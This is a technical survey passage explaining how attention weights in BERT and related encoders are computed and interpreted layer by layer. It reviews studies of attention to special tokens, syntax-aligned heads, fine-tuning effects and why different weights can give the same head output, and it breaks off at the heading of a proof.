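# Attention weights layer by layer in BERT-style models: standard attention, effective attention and the tracing of information flow

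## What an attention weight is, and what reading it as information flow assumes

Attention weights are the numbers a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, uses to mix the vectors of different words. Each word has a row of positive weights that sum to one, with one weight for every word in the text, including itself. The rows form a square table, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. A natural reading of a dark cell in the row for "it" and the column for "dog" is that information about "dog" passes to "it".

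This reading dates back to the paper that introduced the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret, and included some attention maps in an appendix. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) called visualizing attention weights the "easiest and most popular" way to interpret a model's decisions, and cited studies of BERT among its examples.

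### BERT

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a text encoder that produces one vector per input token. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Some are whole words and others are fragments, so "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". Two special tokens matter a great deal for attention studies. [CLS] opens every input, and [SEP] marks the end of each text segment. A pair of sentences enters as [CLS], the first sentence, [SEP], the second sentence, [SEP]. The starting vector at each position is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the token, its segment and its position. An input can have up to 512 tokens.

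Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, using two tasks. In one of them, masked language modelling, BERT has to predict 15% of the tokens, chosen at random. Of these, 80% are replaced with a mask token, 10% are replaced with a random word, and 10% are left unchanged. If "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", the sentence may become "my dog is apple" or stay the same, and the correct prediction is still "hairy". Apart from the mask tokens, the input doesn't show which tokens BERT has to predict, so, Devlin and colleagues argue, the network has to keep a usable representation of every token.

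The other task is next sentence prediction. Half of the training pairs are consecutive passages and half are random pairings, and a classifier has to distinguish the two kinds using only the final vector at [CLS].

Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained network to a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, by adding one small output layer and continuing to train all the parameters on labelled examples. Classification tasks use the [CLS] vector, which is why so many attention studies look at the [CLS] row. However, Devlin and colleagues warn that without fine-tuning this vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence. Some attention studies examine the pretrained network and others a fine-tuned one, so their results may differ.

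BERT-base, the version that most of these studies use, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 dimensions and 110 million parameters. Each layer has 12 attention heads that run in parallel, and each head works in 64 dimensions. BERT lets every position draw on every other, whereas the GPT models let a position draw only on positions to its left.

### One encoder layer, step by step

Let d_s be the number of tokens. The input to a layer is a matrix E with d_s rows, one per token, and d = 768 columns. A head multiplies E by three learned matrices, each 768 by 64, and obtains three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. (BERT also adds a constant bias vector to each, which the usual notation leaves out.)

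The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much weight i gives to j. The head takes their dot product and divides it by 8, the square root of 64, to keep the scores from growing with the dimension. A softmax then turns each row of scores s into weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three scores would not change the weights, so a weight is always a share relative to the other tokens in the row. The usual phrase "i attends to j" means only that A_ij is large.

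Next the head uses the weights to average the value vectors. Position i receives 64 numbers: 0.67 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.24 times the second's, plus 0.09 times the third's. An output projection brings the result back to 768 dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues describe this step as laying the results of all the heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that it comes to the same thing to give each head its own slice of that matrix and add up the results. The heads of a layer are thus independent, and one can write down the output of a single head, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, do:

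head output = A T, where T = E W_V H

Here A is the d_s by d_s attention matrix. W_V is the matrix that produces the value vectors, of size d by d_v, where d_v = 64 is the head dimension. H is the head's slice of the output projection, of size d_v by d. T has one row per token, the token's value vector after the output projection. Row i of the head output is then

Σ_j A_ij T_j

Different parts of the head produce the two factors in this sum, A and T. Queries and keys determine A, which sets where position i draws information from. W_V and H determine T, which is what it draws from each position. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. An attention heat map shows A but not T.

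The layer then adds the outputs of its 12 heads to the vector already at the position; this addition is the residual connection. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the resulting 768 numbers to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Next, a feed-forward block expands each vector to 3,072 dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. Another residual connection and another normalisation complete the layer. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Within a layer, only attention makes the vector at one position depend on the vectors at others.

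BERT-base computes 144 attention matrices for every input, one per head. For a text of 128 tokens that is nearly 2.4 million weights, so anyone who plots them must select some or average them. Abnar and Zuidema, for instance, average over all the heads in a layer.

### Four meanings of "information flow"

Researchers write of attention moving, collecting or passing on information, and they mean at least four different things by it.

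The most literal sense of information flow is *contribution*, the vector A_ij T_j that token j adds to the layer's sum at position i. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) analyse BERT in these terms in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, and Elhage and colleagues mean the same operation when they describe moving information as the fundamental action of a head. Contribution is exact, but it describes one head in one layer and doesn't show whether anything higher in the model depends on it.

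*Sensitivity* is a derivative that measures how much a vector or a prediction would change if an input word's vector changed very slightly. Brunner and colleagues built a measure of this kind, Hidden Token Attribution. For a given position and layer, they compute the gradient of the hidden vector with respect to each input word's vector, take its length, and divide by the sum of these lengths over all the input words, which gives each word a share between 0 and 1. The gradient includes every path through the layers below, whether or not it goes through attention, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the actual input.

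One can also measure a *removal effect*, which is how much the output changes when a word is taken away. Abnar and Zuidema use a method called blank-out, which replaces the input tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the predicted probability of the correct class changes. Variants of the experiment cut a single attention link or patch in a vector from a different input.

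The last meaning is *decodability*. Information about a word is present at a position if an observer can recover it from the vector there, usually by training a small classifier called a probe. Brunner and colleagues train a map from hidden vectors back to input vectors and check whether the nearest input vector in the same sentence belongs to the right token. *InfoFlow* (2026) also uses this meaning when it reports that, in trained two-layer transformers, the token to which a head gives its largest weight can be recovered from the resulting vector.

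A small example shows how the four differ. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two words, "these" and "cats", and each word's row of T has a single coordinate, +2 if the word is plural and −2 if it is singular. The weighted sum is 2. A later unit outputs 1 if this sum exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise.

"Cats" contributes half of the sum, but the unit's sensitivity to "cats" is zero because a slight change in its value leaves the sum well above the threshold of 1.5. Replacing "cats" with a blank of value 0, with the weights unchanged, lowers the sum to 1 and switches the unit off, so the removal effect is as large as it can be. If the threshold were 0.5, the removal effect would also be zero, although the contribution would be the same. An observer can decode with certainty that "cats" was plural, because only two plural words give a sum of 2. If the input is the ungrammatical "these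 cat", the two terms are +1 and −1, each the same size as before, and they sum to 0. "This cats" also gives 0, so an observer could not tell from that sum which of the two words was plural.

Trained networks show similar gaps, and recent experiments document the gap between decoding and intervention particularly well. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines two-layer, one-head networks that process nested brackets. Probes recover the nesting depth early on, yet deleting the directions they rely on has almost no effect, while masking only the attention link to the bracket on top of the stack makes performance collapse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds a mismatch in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. The count is easy to decode from final-layer vectors that no longer affect the answer, while patching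 middle-layer vectors flips the answer even though little information about the count can be decoded from them. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a much deeper network, in which a conversation partner's expertise is most decodable at layer 8 but begins to affect the output only near layer 36.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a network that computes numerical answers. Its decodable states correspond to stages of the computation, but they don't identify which information the output uses. Together, these results show that a successful probe and a successful intervention are separate findings. None of the networks is much like BERT-base, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a probe succeeds there when an intervention would fail.

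### From a high weight to a claim about flow

In a typical case, a heat map for layer 8 of BERT shows a weight of 0.6 in the row for "it" and the column for "dog", and a researcher concludes that information about "dog" flows to "it" in that layer. The researcher has observed only one entry in one matrix. The conclusion, and any broader account built on such conclusions, rests on five premises. Even if all five hold, "flows" means only that "dog" contributes to "it". Claiming that the output is sensitive to "dog", or would change if "dog" were removed, requires separate evidence.

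1. The weight measures the amount moved. Kobayashi and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind all analysis by weights alone: the larger the weight on an input vector, the larger its contribution to the output. In the notation above, the number A_ij stands in for the size of the whole term A_ij T_j. If "dog" has a weight of 0.6 and "the" has 0.1, then "dog" supplied six times as much.

2. No other weights fit the output. The rest of the network receives the product A T and never sees A itself. For 0.6 to be a fact about what the rest of the network receives, no different row of weights may give the same sum with the same T. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable when the head's output determines them uniquely. The premise is the reason for a distinction in terms: Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, call the softmax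 weights *standard attention*, as opposed to *effective attention*, which leaves out any component of the weights that T cancels to zero.

3. Each position still stands for its word. The vector that receives the weight in layer 8 sits where "dog" entered the network, but seven layers have already worked on it. Brunner and colleagues list common practices that take the link between position and word for granted, among them drawing attention as lines between words and adding up the attention to one position over several layers. Classifiers trained on attention weights can depend on it as well. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, collect the weights between two tokens from all 144 heads into one long vector and use it to predict the grammatical relation between the two words.

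4. Layers can be chained. A single map covers a single step, and a claim that "dog" reached [CLS] by the top layer has to join many of them. Abnar and Zuidema do this by treating each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link, multiplying the proportions along every path and adding up the paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through the case of three tokens and two layers. Suppose [CLS] in layer 2 takes 0.5 from its own position, 0.3 from the second and 0.2 from the third, and suppose those positions took 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 from "dog" in layer 1. The share of "dog" in [CLS] is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.31.

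5. Attention is the only route. The 0.6 is a share of what one head collects. To treat it as a share of everything that arrives at "it" is to let the attention sublayer stand for the whole layer, including the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward block. Some researchers write the restriction into their definitions instead. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use "information flow" strictly for the propagation that a product of attention matrices encodes, and they add that the actual hidden vectors also depend on the value and output projections, the normalisation and the feed-forward blocks.

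## What standard attention shows from the first layer to the last

Most of what researchers know about BERT's attention layer by layer goes back to a handful of papers from 2019. In each, the researchers ran many texts through a network, saved the attention maps of all its heads, and reduced each head's maps to a few numbers to compare across layers. Later studies have reproduced the main patterns and applied the method to newer encoders.

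### How a layer-wise analysis works

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment had at most 128 tokens from two consecutive paragraphs, in the format of BERT's pretraining but without masked words. For every head they computed the average weight that falls on a given kind of token, such as [SEP] or commas. This is a share of all the weight the head hands out:

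share of kind c = Σ A_ij · [token j is of kind c] / Σ A_ij

The sums run over all texts, all rows i and all columns j, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every row sums to one, so the denominator equals the number of rows, unless the analyst leaves some columns out.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) applies this measure to parts of speech in GPT-2 small, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads, and uses several other measures of the same form. Changing the condition in the bracket to whether tokens i and j are grammatically related gives the head's *dependency alignment*. Replacing the whole bracket with the distance between i and j in tokens gives the head's mean attention distance.

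Two further measures describe how concentrated the weights are and how much they vary between texts. The entropy of a row, −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij, is 0 if all the weight is on one token and about 4.85 if the weight is spread evenly over 128 tokens. Vig and Belinkov's *variability* compares each map with the head's average map, cell by cell. A value near 0 means that the head produces almost the same weights for every text, so position alone determines them. Higher values mean that the weights depend on the words.

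Averaging attention maps across texts can create a pattern that single maps hardly show. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, summed the maps of a 12-layer BERT cell by cell over many texts of 128 tokens. The sums have a dark diagonal, which means that tokens give weight to themselves or to a direct neighbour. The map of a single text looks quite different, and in the last layer it consists mostly of dark columns at full stops and commas. Summing strengthens the diagonal because it falls in the same cells in every text, but blurs the punctuation columns because their positions vary. Averaging by kind of token, as Clark and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

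### Most of the weight goes to special tokens and punctuation

Clark and colleagues found that BERT's early heads often attend to [CLS], its middle heads to [SEP], and its deep heads to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives over half of all the attention. Most segments have 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so an even spread would give [SEP] 1/64 of the attention.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, saw the same shift from [CLS] in earlier layers to [SEP] in later ones after fine-tuning BERT-base on each of seven tasks. Their maps contained many vertical stripes, columns that receive weight from nearly every row, and these were almost entirely special tokens. They had expected the stripes to mark linguistically important words, so they measured the attention that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations receive.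 A few heads gave nouns, direct objects or negations more weight than before fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible beside those on [CLS] and [SEP].

Recent work treats the concentration as an established fact. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, classes it under "attention sinks", the current name for tokens that receive large weights regardless of their meaning. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, reports that deeper layers of BERT-like models attend more to [SEP] or the punctuation at the end of a sentence than to [CLS], and counts this as a defect for systems that use the [CLS] vector to represent the sentence. Halevi and colleagues agree with the 2019 papers that attention concentrates on [CLS] in the first layers and on sentence punctuation in the last. In the middle layers, however, they describe attention along the diagonal, whereas Clark and colleagues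 found it concentrated on [SEP]. Halevi and colleagues illustrate their description with maps of a single text, so Clark and colleagues' averages over 1,000 segments are the better guide to the middle layers.

GPT-2 has no [CLS] or [SEP], but its attention also concentrates on one position. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is, and that in some heads the share is above 97%. They called this null attention and left it out of their analysis, so their results describe the remaining 43%.

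Studies of BERT make similar exclusions. Clark and colleagues ignore [CLS] and [SEP] when they look for the word a head attends to most. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], 0.06 to a verb and less to everything else would then count as attending to the verb. A head's "most-attended word" can therefore have a small weight, though Clark and colleagues report that the exclusion makes no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads.

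Clark and colleagues suggest that the weight may collect on these tokens because [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and never masked, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". The uncased version of BERT has a similar pattern, which they take as evidence that the pattern is not an accident of training. They also considered whether [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to use. If it did, [SEP] should spread its attention weight over the segment, but more than 90% of that weight stays on the [SEP] tokens. They therefore speculate that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing, and support this with a gradient test.

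### Position and breadth

Some heads attend by position. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads (in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8) that put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five (in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6) that put more than half on the next token. Most heads give little weight to the current token.

Other heads, especially in the lower layers, attend very broadly and typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a "bag of vectors", an average of the text that ignores word order. This follows almost directly from the attention pattern, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors and nearly equal weights make it nearly an average. The content of that average still depends on the value vectors, which the attention map doesn't show. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive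 Neurons* (2025) continues this line of work by splitting attention into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. In the first layer, heads whose positional part is broad form stable linear summaries of the surrounding text, which the paper uses to find neurons that respond to context.

The [CLS] row of the last layer is also broad, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues find this sensible, since BERT uses the final [CLS] vector for next sentence prediction and has to gather information from the whole input. In fine-tuned models, however, Kovaleva and colleagues found that the largest weight in this row goes to [SEP] in four of their seven tasks and to punctuation in the other three.

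In GPT-2, attention spans the greatest distances in the deepest layers. Vig and Belinkov interpret this as confirming that deep layers capture long-range relationships, but heads in the same layer differ widely, and distances can be large for different reasons. Many heads in the first two layers (layers 0 and 1, as GPT-2 studies count from 0) have high distances because they spread their weight over everything. Head 1 in layer 5 has the largest mean distance of all, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. It focuses on individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart.

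Clark and colleagues also compared BERT's heads with one another. They measured the distance between two heads by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, summed over all tokens. Heads in the same layer tend to be close together. Clark and colleagues call this a bit surprising, since other researchers had improved machine translation by training heads to behave differently. They suggest the cause may be BERT's training method, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero.

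Heads within a layer may differ more in what they do than in their attention maps. If two heads each put 80% of their weight on [SEP], their maps count as similar even if the remaining 20% goes to entirely different words. Halevi and colleagues give an example from the last layer, where nearly all the heads have the same column-shaped maps. For each head, they computed the dot product between the output vectors, before the output projection, for every pair of positions. In one head, high values connect identical words across the whole text, while in the others they mostly connect tokens fairly near each other.

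### Heads that match grammatical relations

The best-known result of the 2019 papers is that the attention of some heads matches grammatical relations. A dependency parse links each word to its parent, the word it depends on, such as "the" to "dog" in "the dog" or an object to its verb. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a ready-made classifier whose prediction for a word is the other word with the largest attention weight. BERT splits about 8% of the words in their data into several tokens, so they first converted the token-level attention maps to word-level maps by summing the weights to a split word's tokens and averaging the weights from them. They then compared the predictions with the Penn Treebank's parses of *Wall Street Journal* text, both from word to parent and from parent to word.

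A high score means little without a baseline, because grammar is closely tied to word order. For instance, a determiner often comes right before its noun. For each relation, the baseline in this study always guesses the word at the fixed distance that works best.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer on more data. They used a different treebank and ignored the direction of the link. The table gives the best head's percentage accuracy for six relations in both studies, with the positional baseline for each.

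| Relation | BERT-base, best head (Clark and colleagues) | Baseline | BERT-large, best head (Htut and colleagues) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

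Determiners and direct objects stand out in both studies. For adjectives and adverbs, the best head scores less than ten points above a rule based only on position. For nouns that modify other nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head scores 70.4%, compared with a baseline of 70.2%.

Choosing the best of 144 or 384 heads favours the attention maps, since some head may do well by luck. Htut and colleagues checked this with a BERT-large with random weights. Its best heads reach only 11% to 22%, far below the trained heads, so selection can't explain the results. RoBERTa, a refinement of the same design, scores below the uncased BERT-large on nearly every relation, with 69.3% on objects and 74.4% on determiners, for example, so a better language model doesn't necessarily have heads that match a parse more closely.

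Clark and colleagues also found an attention head that specializes in coreference, the link between expressions such as "the company" and "it" that refer to the same thing. For 65% of the mentions in a standard dataset, head 4 of layer 5 gives its largest weight to a correct earlier mention. Choosing the nearest earlier mention is correct in 27% of cases, choosing one with the same main word is correct in 52%, and a small rule-based system is correct in 69%.

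No head parses whole sentences. The best one in BERT-base picks the right parent for 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word to the right. Htut and colleagues also looked for a head that could parse whole sentences. They treated each attention map as a network of weighted links and extracted its maximum spanning tree, the tree with the largest total weight, starting from the true root of the sentence. These trees were only slightly better than those of a rule that makes each word depend on its neighbour, even though the rule was not given the root.

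Vig and Belinkov's results for GPT-2 show that a head can match grammar without using it. Dependency alignment is strongest in the middle layers, in line with studies that probe the vectors. However, the head with the highest alignment, head 11 in layer 4, attends to the previous token regardless of content (its variability is 0.004). Its alignment is 0.42, which matches the 42% chance that adjacent tokens in the corpus are grammatically related. That chance falls to 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten, so any head that attends to nearby tokens will have a fairly high alignment. Across all heads, the correlation between distance and alignment is −0.73.

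Kovaleva and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in BERT, where the heads that seemed to link verbs with subjects, or nouns with pronouns, were the ones with diagonal maps. They suspect this is partly because related words in English are often adjacent, and suggest repeating the work in languages with freer word order.

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested meaning-based relations from FrameNet, a database that marks, for example, who feels the emotion in "He was becoming agitated". To avoid adjacent words, they kept 473 short sentences in which the related words stand at least two tokens apart. In two of the 144 heads, the largest weight between related words averaged about 0.20, above the 99th percentile for all heads. The percentile adds little if it refers to the 144 averages, because the top two of 144 values always lie above it. The researchers call the finding limited evidence, which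 seems right.

### Combining the heads

Grammatical information could also be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe that estimates the probability that word i is the parent of word j:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σ_k (w_k A^k_ij + u_k A^k_ji) )

A^k is the map of head k, and the sum runs over all 144 heads. The probe learns only 288 weights, one per head and direction, and leaves BERT unchanged. After training on parsed sentences, it finds the right parent for 61% of words. A second version computes each head's two weights from the two words' GloVe vectors, a standard kind of word vector, so it can rely on the determiner head when one of the words is "the". This version reaches 77%.

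The second version reaches only 30% with maps from a BERT whose upper parts are random, so it needs the trained maps. But a small network that is given the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, reaches 58%, nearly as much as the maps alone. The clearest evidence for grammar in the maps is therefore the rise from 58% to 77% when the classifier has both words and maps.

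Clark and colleagues compare the 77% with the 80% of a structural probe, a method that reads parse trees from BERT's vectors, and conclude that the vectors don't hold much more syntactic information than the maps. This is doubtful, because the structural probe uses a single layer, ignores the direction of links, and predicts distances in the tree instead of parents. Clark and colleagues themselves say that the scores aren't directly comparable. Htut and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that attention weights may not reveal much of the syntax such models are known to learn. The two groups' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Htut and colleagues read heads one at a time without any training, while Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on all of them together.

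*Derivational Probing* (2025) similarly distinguishes attention studies, which show that certain heads align with dependency relations, from the structural probe, which shows that whole trees are implicit in the vectors. The paper uses the vectors to track the layers at which the small parts of a tree and its overall structure appear.

The attention probe's success shows that grammar can be decoded from BERT's attention maps. The probe is an outside classifier trained on labelled parses, and it uses all 144 maps at once, which no part of BERT does.

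### Five kinds of map, and the effect of fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues looked at whole maps instead of single weights. By inspection they arrived at five classes:

- *vertical*: columns at special tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP];
- *diagonal*: attention to the previous or next token;
- *vertical and diagonal*: a mixture of the two;
- *block*: attention within each of two sentences;
- *heterogeneous*: everything else, with no distinct structure and large variation between inputs.

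They labelled about 400 maps by hand, of which 30% were vertical, and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. They then applied it to the maps of the seven fine-tuned models, using up to 1,000 examples per task. The share of heterogeneous maps ranged from 32% for a paraphrase task (MRPC) to 61% for a task on duplicate Quora questions (QQP).

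They interpret this share as an upper limit on the heads that could capture meaningful structure beyond adjacency and separators. The limit may be too low, because the classes describe the dominant visual pattern of a map, and a grammatical pattern may not be the dominant one. For example, Clark and colleagues' best head for direct objects, head 10 in layer 8, links objects to their verbs, but words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Its map would have a strong [SEP] column and a few dark cells elsewhere, so the classifier could easily classify it as vertical.

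To measure how fine-tuning changes attention, Kovaleva and colleagues fed the same examples to the pretrained and fine-tuned networks and computed the cosine similarity between each head's two attention maps, flattened into vectors. The last two layers changed most in six of the seven tasks, with QQP as the exception. Since fine-tuning also raised the scores by 35.9 points on average, they concluded that the last two layers encode task-specific features and that earlier layers hold more basic information.

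The measurement supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest entries, and in the middle layers those are the weights on [SEP]. Suppose a row has 0.8 on [SEP] and 0.2 on one word, and after fine-tuning it has 0.8 on [SEP] and 0.2 on a different word. All the weight on actual words has moved, but the similarity between the two rows is still 0.94. This effect could account for some of the apparent stability of the middle layers.

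The link with performance is weaker still. Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, including the value matrices, the feed-forward blocks and the new output layer, and comparing scores doesn't separate their effects. The attention maps of the last layers could also change just because their inputs have changed. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the starting point. Before fine-tuning, the network scored 49.1% on a two-class sentiment task, about as well as guessing.

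Htut and colleagues examined how fine-tuning affects the accuracy with which attention heads identify grammatical relations. They used uncased BERT-large fine-tuned on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, and on MNLI, where it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of the best heads hardly changed with CoLA, although that task is about grammar. With MNLI it fell slightly for most relations but rose for adverbial clauses, from 26.6% to 34.5%, and for clauses that serve as subjects, from 48.1% to 63.0%. The second gain probably amounts to only four clauses, since every percentage reported for that relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the treebank contains about 27 such clauses.

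The two findings are compatible. All of Clark and colleagues' best grammatical heads in BERT-base are in layers 4 to 9, below the two layers that fine-tuning changes most. If the grammatical heads in BERT-large are similarly placed, fine-tuning can change the top layers a lot while leaving these heads mostly unchanged.

### Argument structure in BERT

A study from February 2026 returns to BERT-base with a question from construction grammar, the theory that abstract sentence patterns carry meaning of their own. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, compare four such patterns:

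- the resultative ("She painted the wall red");
- caused motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage");
- the ditransitive ("She gave him a book");
- the *way* construction ("He fought his way to the top").

The researchers searched the fiction sections of a British and an American corpus for sequences of word classes, such as a verb, a possessive and the word "way", checked the results by hand, and kept 200 sentences for each construction. They did not fine-tune BERT.

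For each head, they summed the attention that a given word receives from the rest of the sentence. They measured how well this total separates two constructions with the Fisher discriminant ratio, (mean_a − mean_b)² / (variance_a + variance_b). If objects receive 2.0 on average in one construction and 1.0 in the other, each with a variance of 0.25, the ratio is 2. The object had the highest ratio in almost all layers, with a peak in layers 4 to 7. The verb had the second-highest ratio and followed a similar pattern across layers, while the subject and [CLS] had low ratios throughout.

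Linear probes that predicted the construction from a single vector were at chance (25%) in layer 1. From layer 2 to the last layer, their accuracy was above 90% for every kind of word tested, including the subject and [CLS]. The probes succeeded at the subject even though the attention it receives barely differs between constructions, so similar attention across constructions is no evidence that a word's vector lacks information about the construction.

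Liu and Wu infer that BERT builds a representation spread over the whole sentence by focusing its attention on the relation between verb and object. Their measure can't show this, because it totals incoming attention without recording which words the attention comes from. A high ratio for the object therefore need not involve the verb. The total also grows with the number of words in the sentence, since each row of attention weights sums to one. Kovaleva and colleagues divided by length for this reason, but Liu and Wu describe no such step. Without it, any difference in typical length between the constructions would raise the ratio.

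The fourth construction adds another complication because its object is always the word "way". A head that treats this word differently would separate the *way* construction from the other three even if it were insensitive to sentence patterns. The fixed object also makes the probing result for layer 1 puzzling. A classifier that only recognised "way" as the object would get all the *way* sentences right and a third of the others by guessing, for an accuracy of 50%, twice what Liu and Wu report.

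### A newer encoder

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) analyses a version of ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. The model has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Each option in the input is a marker token followed by a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model scores the option from the vector at its marker. In every third layer, a token can attend to the whole input. In the other layers, it can attend to 64 tokens on each side, which covers most of an average input of 101 tokens.

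Their attention profile shows where the markers attend, averaged over the heads of each layer, with layers counted from 0. In layer 0, the markers put 87.7% of their weight on markers, including themselves. The text that the question is about receives only 3.0% there, but its share rises to 24.2% by layer 12 and 32.6% in the last layer. Because the text makes up 38.5% of the tokens, even this final share is lower than it would be if attention were spread evenly. The markers' attention to the names of their own options is concentrated in six layers between 5 and 20, where it averages 12.3%, compared with 3.5% in the other layers. As in BERT, some heads are specialized. Head 1 in layer 16, for example, puts 74.8% of the markers' weight on the names of their own options.

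Khan and colleagues also compared attention maps with behaviour by moving each name to a different option's description and recording whether the network followed the name or the description. A fine-tuned version followed the name in 58.8% of cases, while a version trained on additional examples with random or misplaced names did so in only 10.9%. Yet in both versions, the layers rank in almost the same order by attention to the name (rank correlation 0.96). The amounts of attention could still differ moderately, but the order does not show that the second version largely ignores misleading names.

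### From pattern to function

Writers easily move from describing where a head attends to describing what function it serves. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues' coreference head as part of the evidence that language models process syntax in a nearly discrete, rule-like way. That head's weights are sharp, but a map of them is not evidence that the network depends on them to process syntax.

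Clark and colleagues were more careful on this point. They wrote that they wanted to understand what a model has learned, not to explain its predictions, and that finding a head that has learned a syntactic relation is important even if a task doesn't always use it. Vig and Belinkov went a little further after looking at the sentences that produce the largest weights in each head. One deep head in GPT-2 attends from an acronym to the phrase it stands for, apparently to the part that would help predict the next letters, and they suggest that this reflects the model's training to predict the next token. This is plausible, but it is based on each head's most extreme examples, and they note that most heads capture several kinds of pattern.

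Two recent studies tested such inferences experimentally. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took four GPT-2 heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to a different noun. The model's predictions still favoured the true subject. Khan and colleagues compared how much attention option names received with how much interventions changed the name-following behaviour. Across windows of four layers, the rank correlation between the attention and the effect of blocking it was 0.73, though there were only 13 windows and they overlapped. Across the 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the name and the effect of disabling that head was 0.01.

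## Why different attention weights can give the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many attention matrices give a BERT-base head exactly the same output, and so lead to the same prediction. Reading attention weights as information flow assumes that no other weights would have given the same output, which is false for such texts.

### An example with three tokens

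Take a head that works in one dimension, and a text of three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, −1 and 0. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the head's output is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.2. The weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) also give 0.2, and so do (0.2, 0, 0.8). The third token's weight can therefore be 0.2, 0 or 0.8 without any change in the output. On a heat map, the third cell would be the palest of the row in the first two cases and by far the darkest in the last. (A softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, but it can come as close as one likes.)

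Moving from one solution to another means adding the same amount to each of the first two weights and subtracting twice that amount from the third. The weights still sum to one, and the two additions cancel in the output because the values 1 and −1 are opposites. The output does determine the first weight minus the second, which is always 0.2.

A token with a value of 0 adds nothing to the output whatever its weight, but the three rows of weights also give the same output when no value is 0. If we add 5 to all three values, they become 6, 4 and 5, and each row gives an output of 5.2. Different weights can give the same output here because the third value is halfway between the other two, so half a unit of weight on each of those contributes as much to the output as a whole unit on the third.

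### The proof

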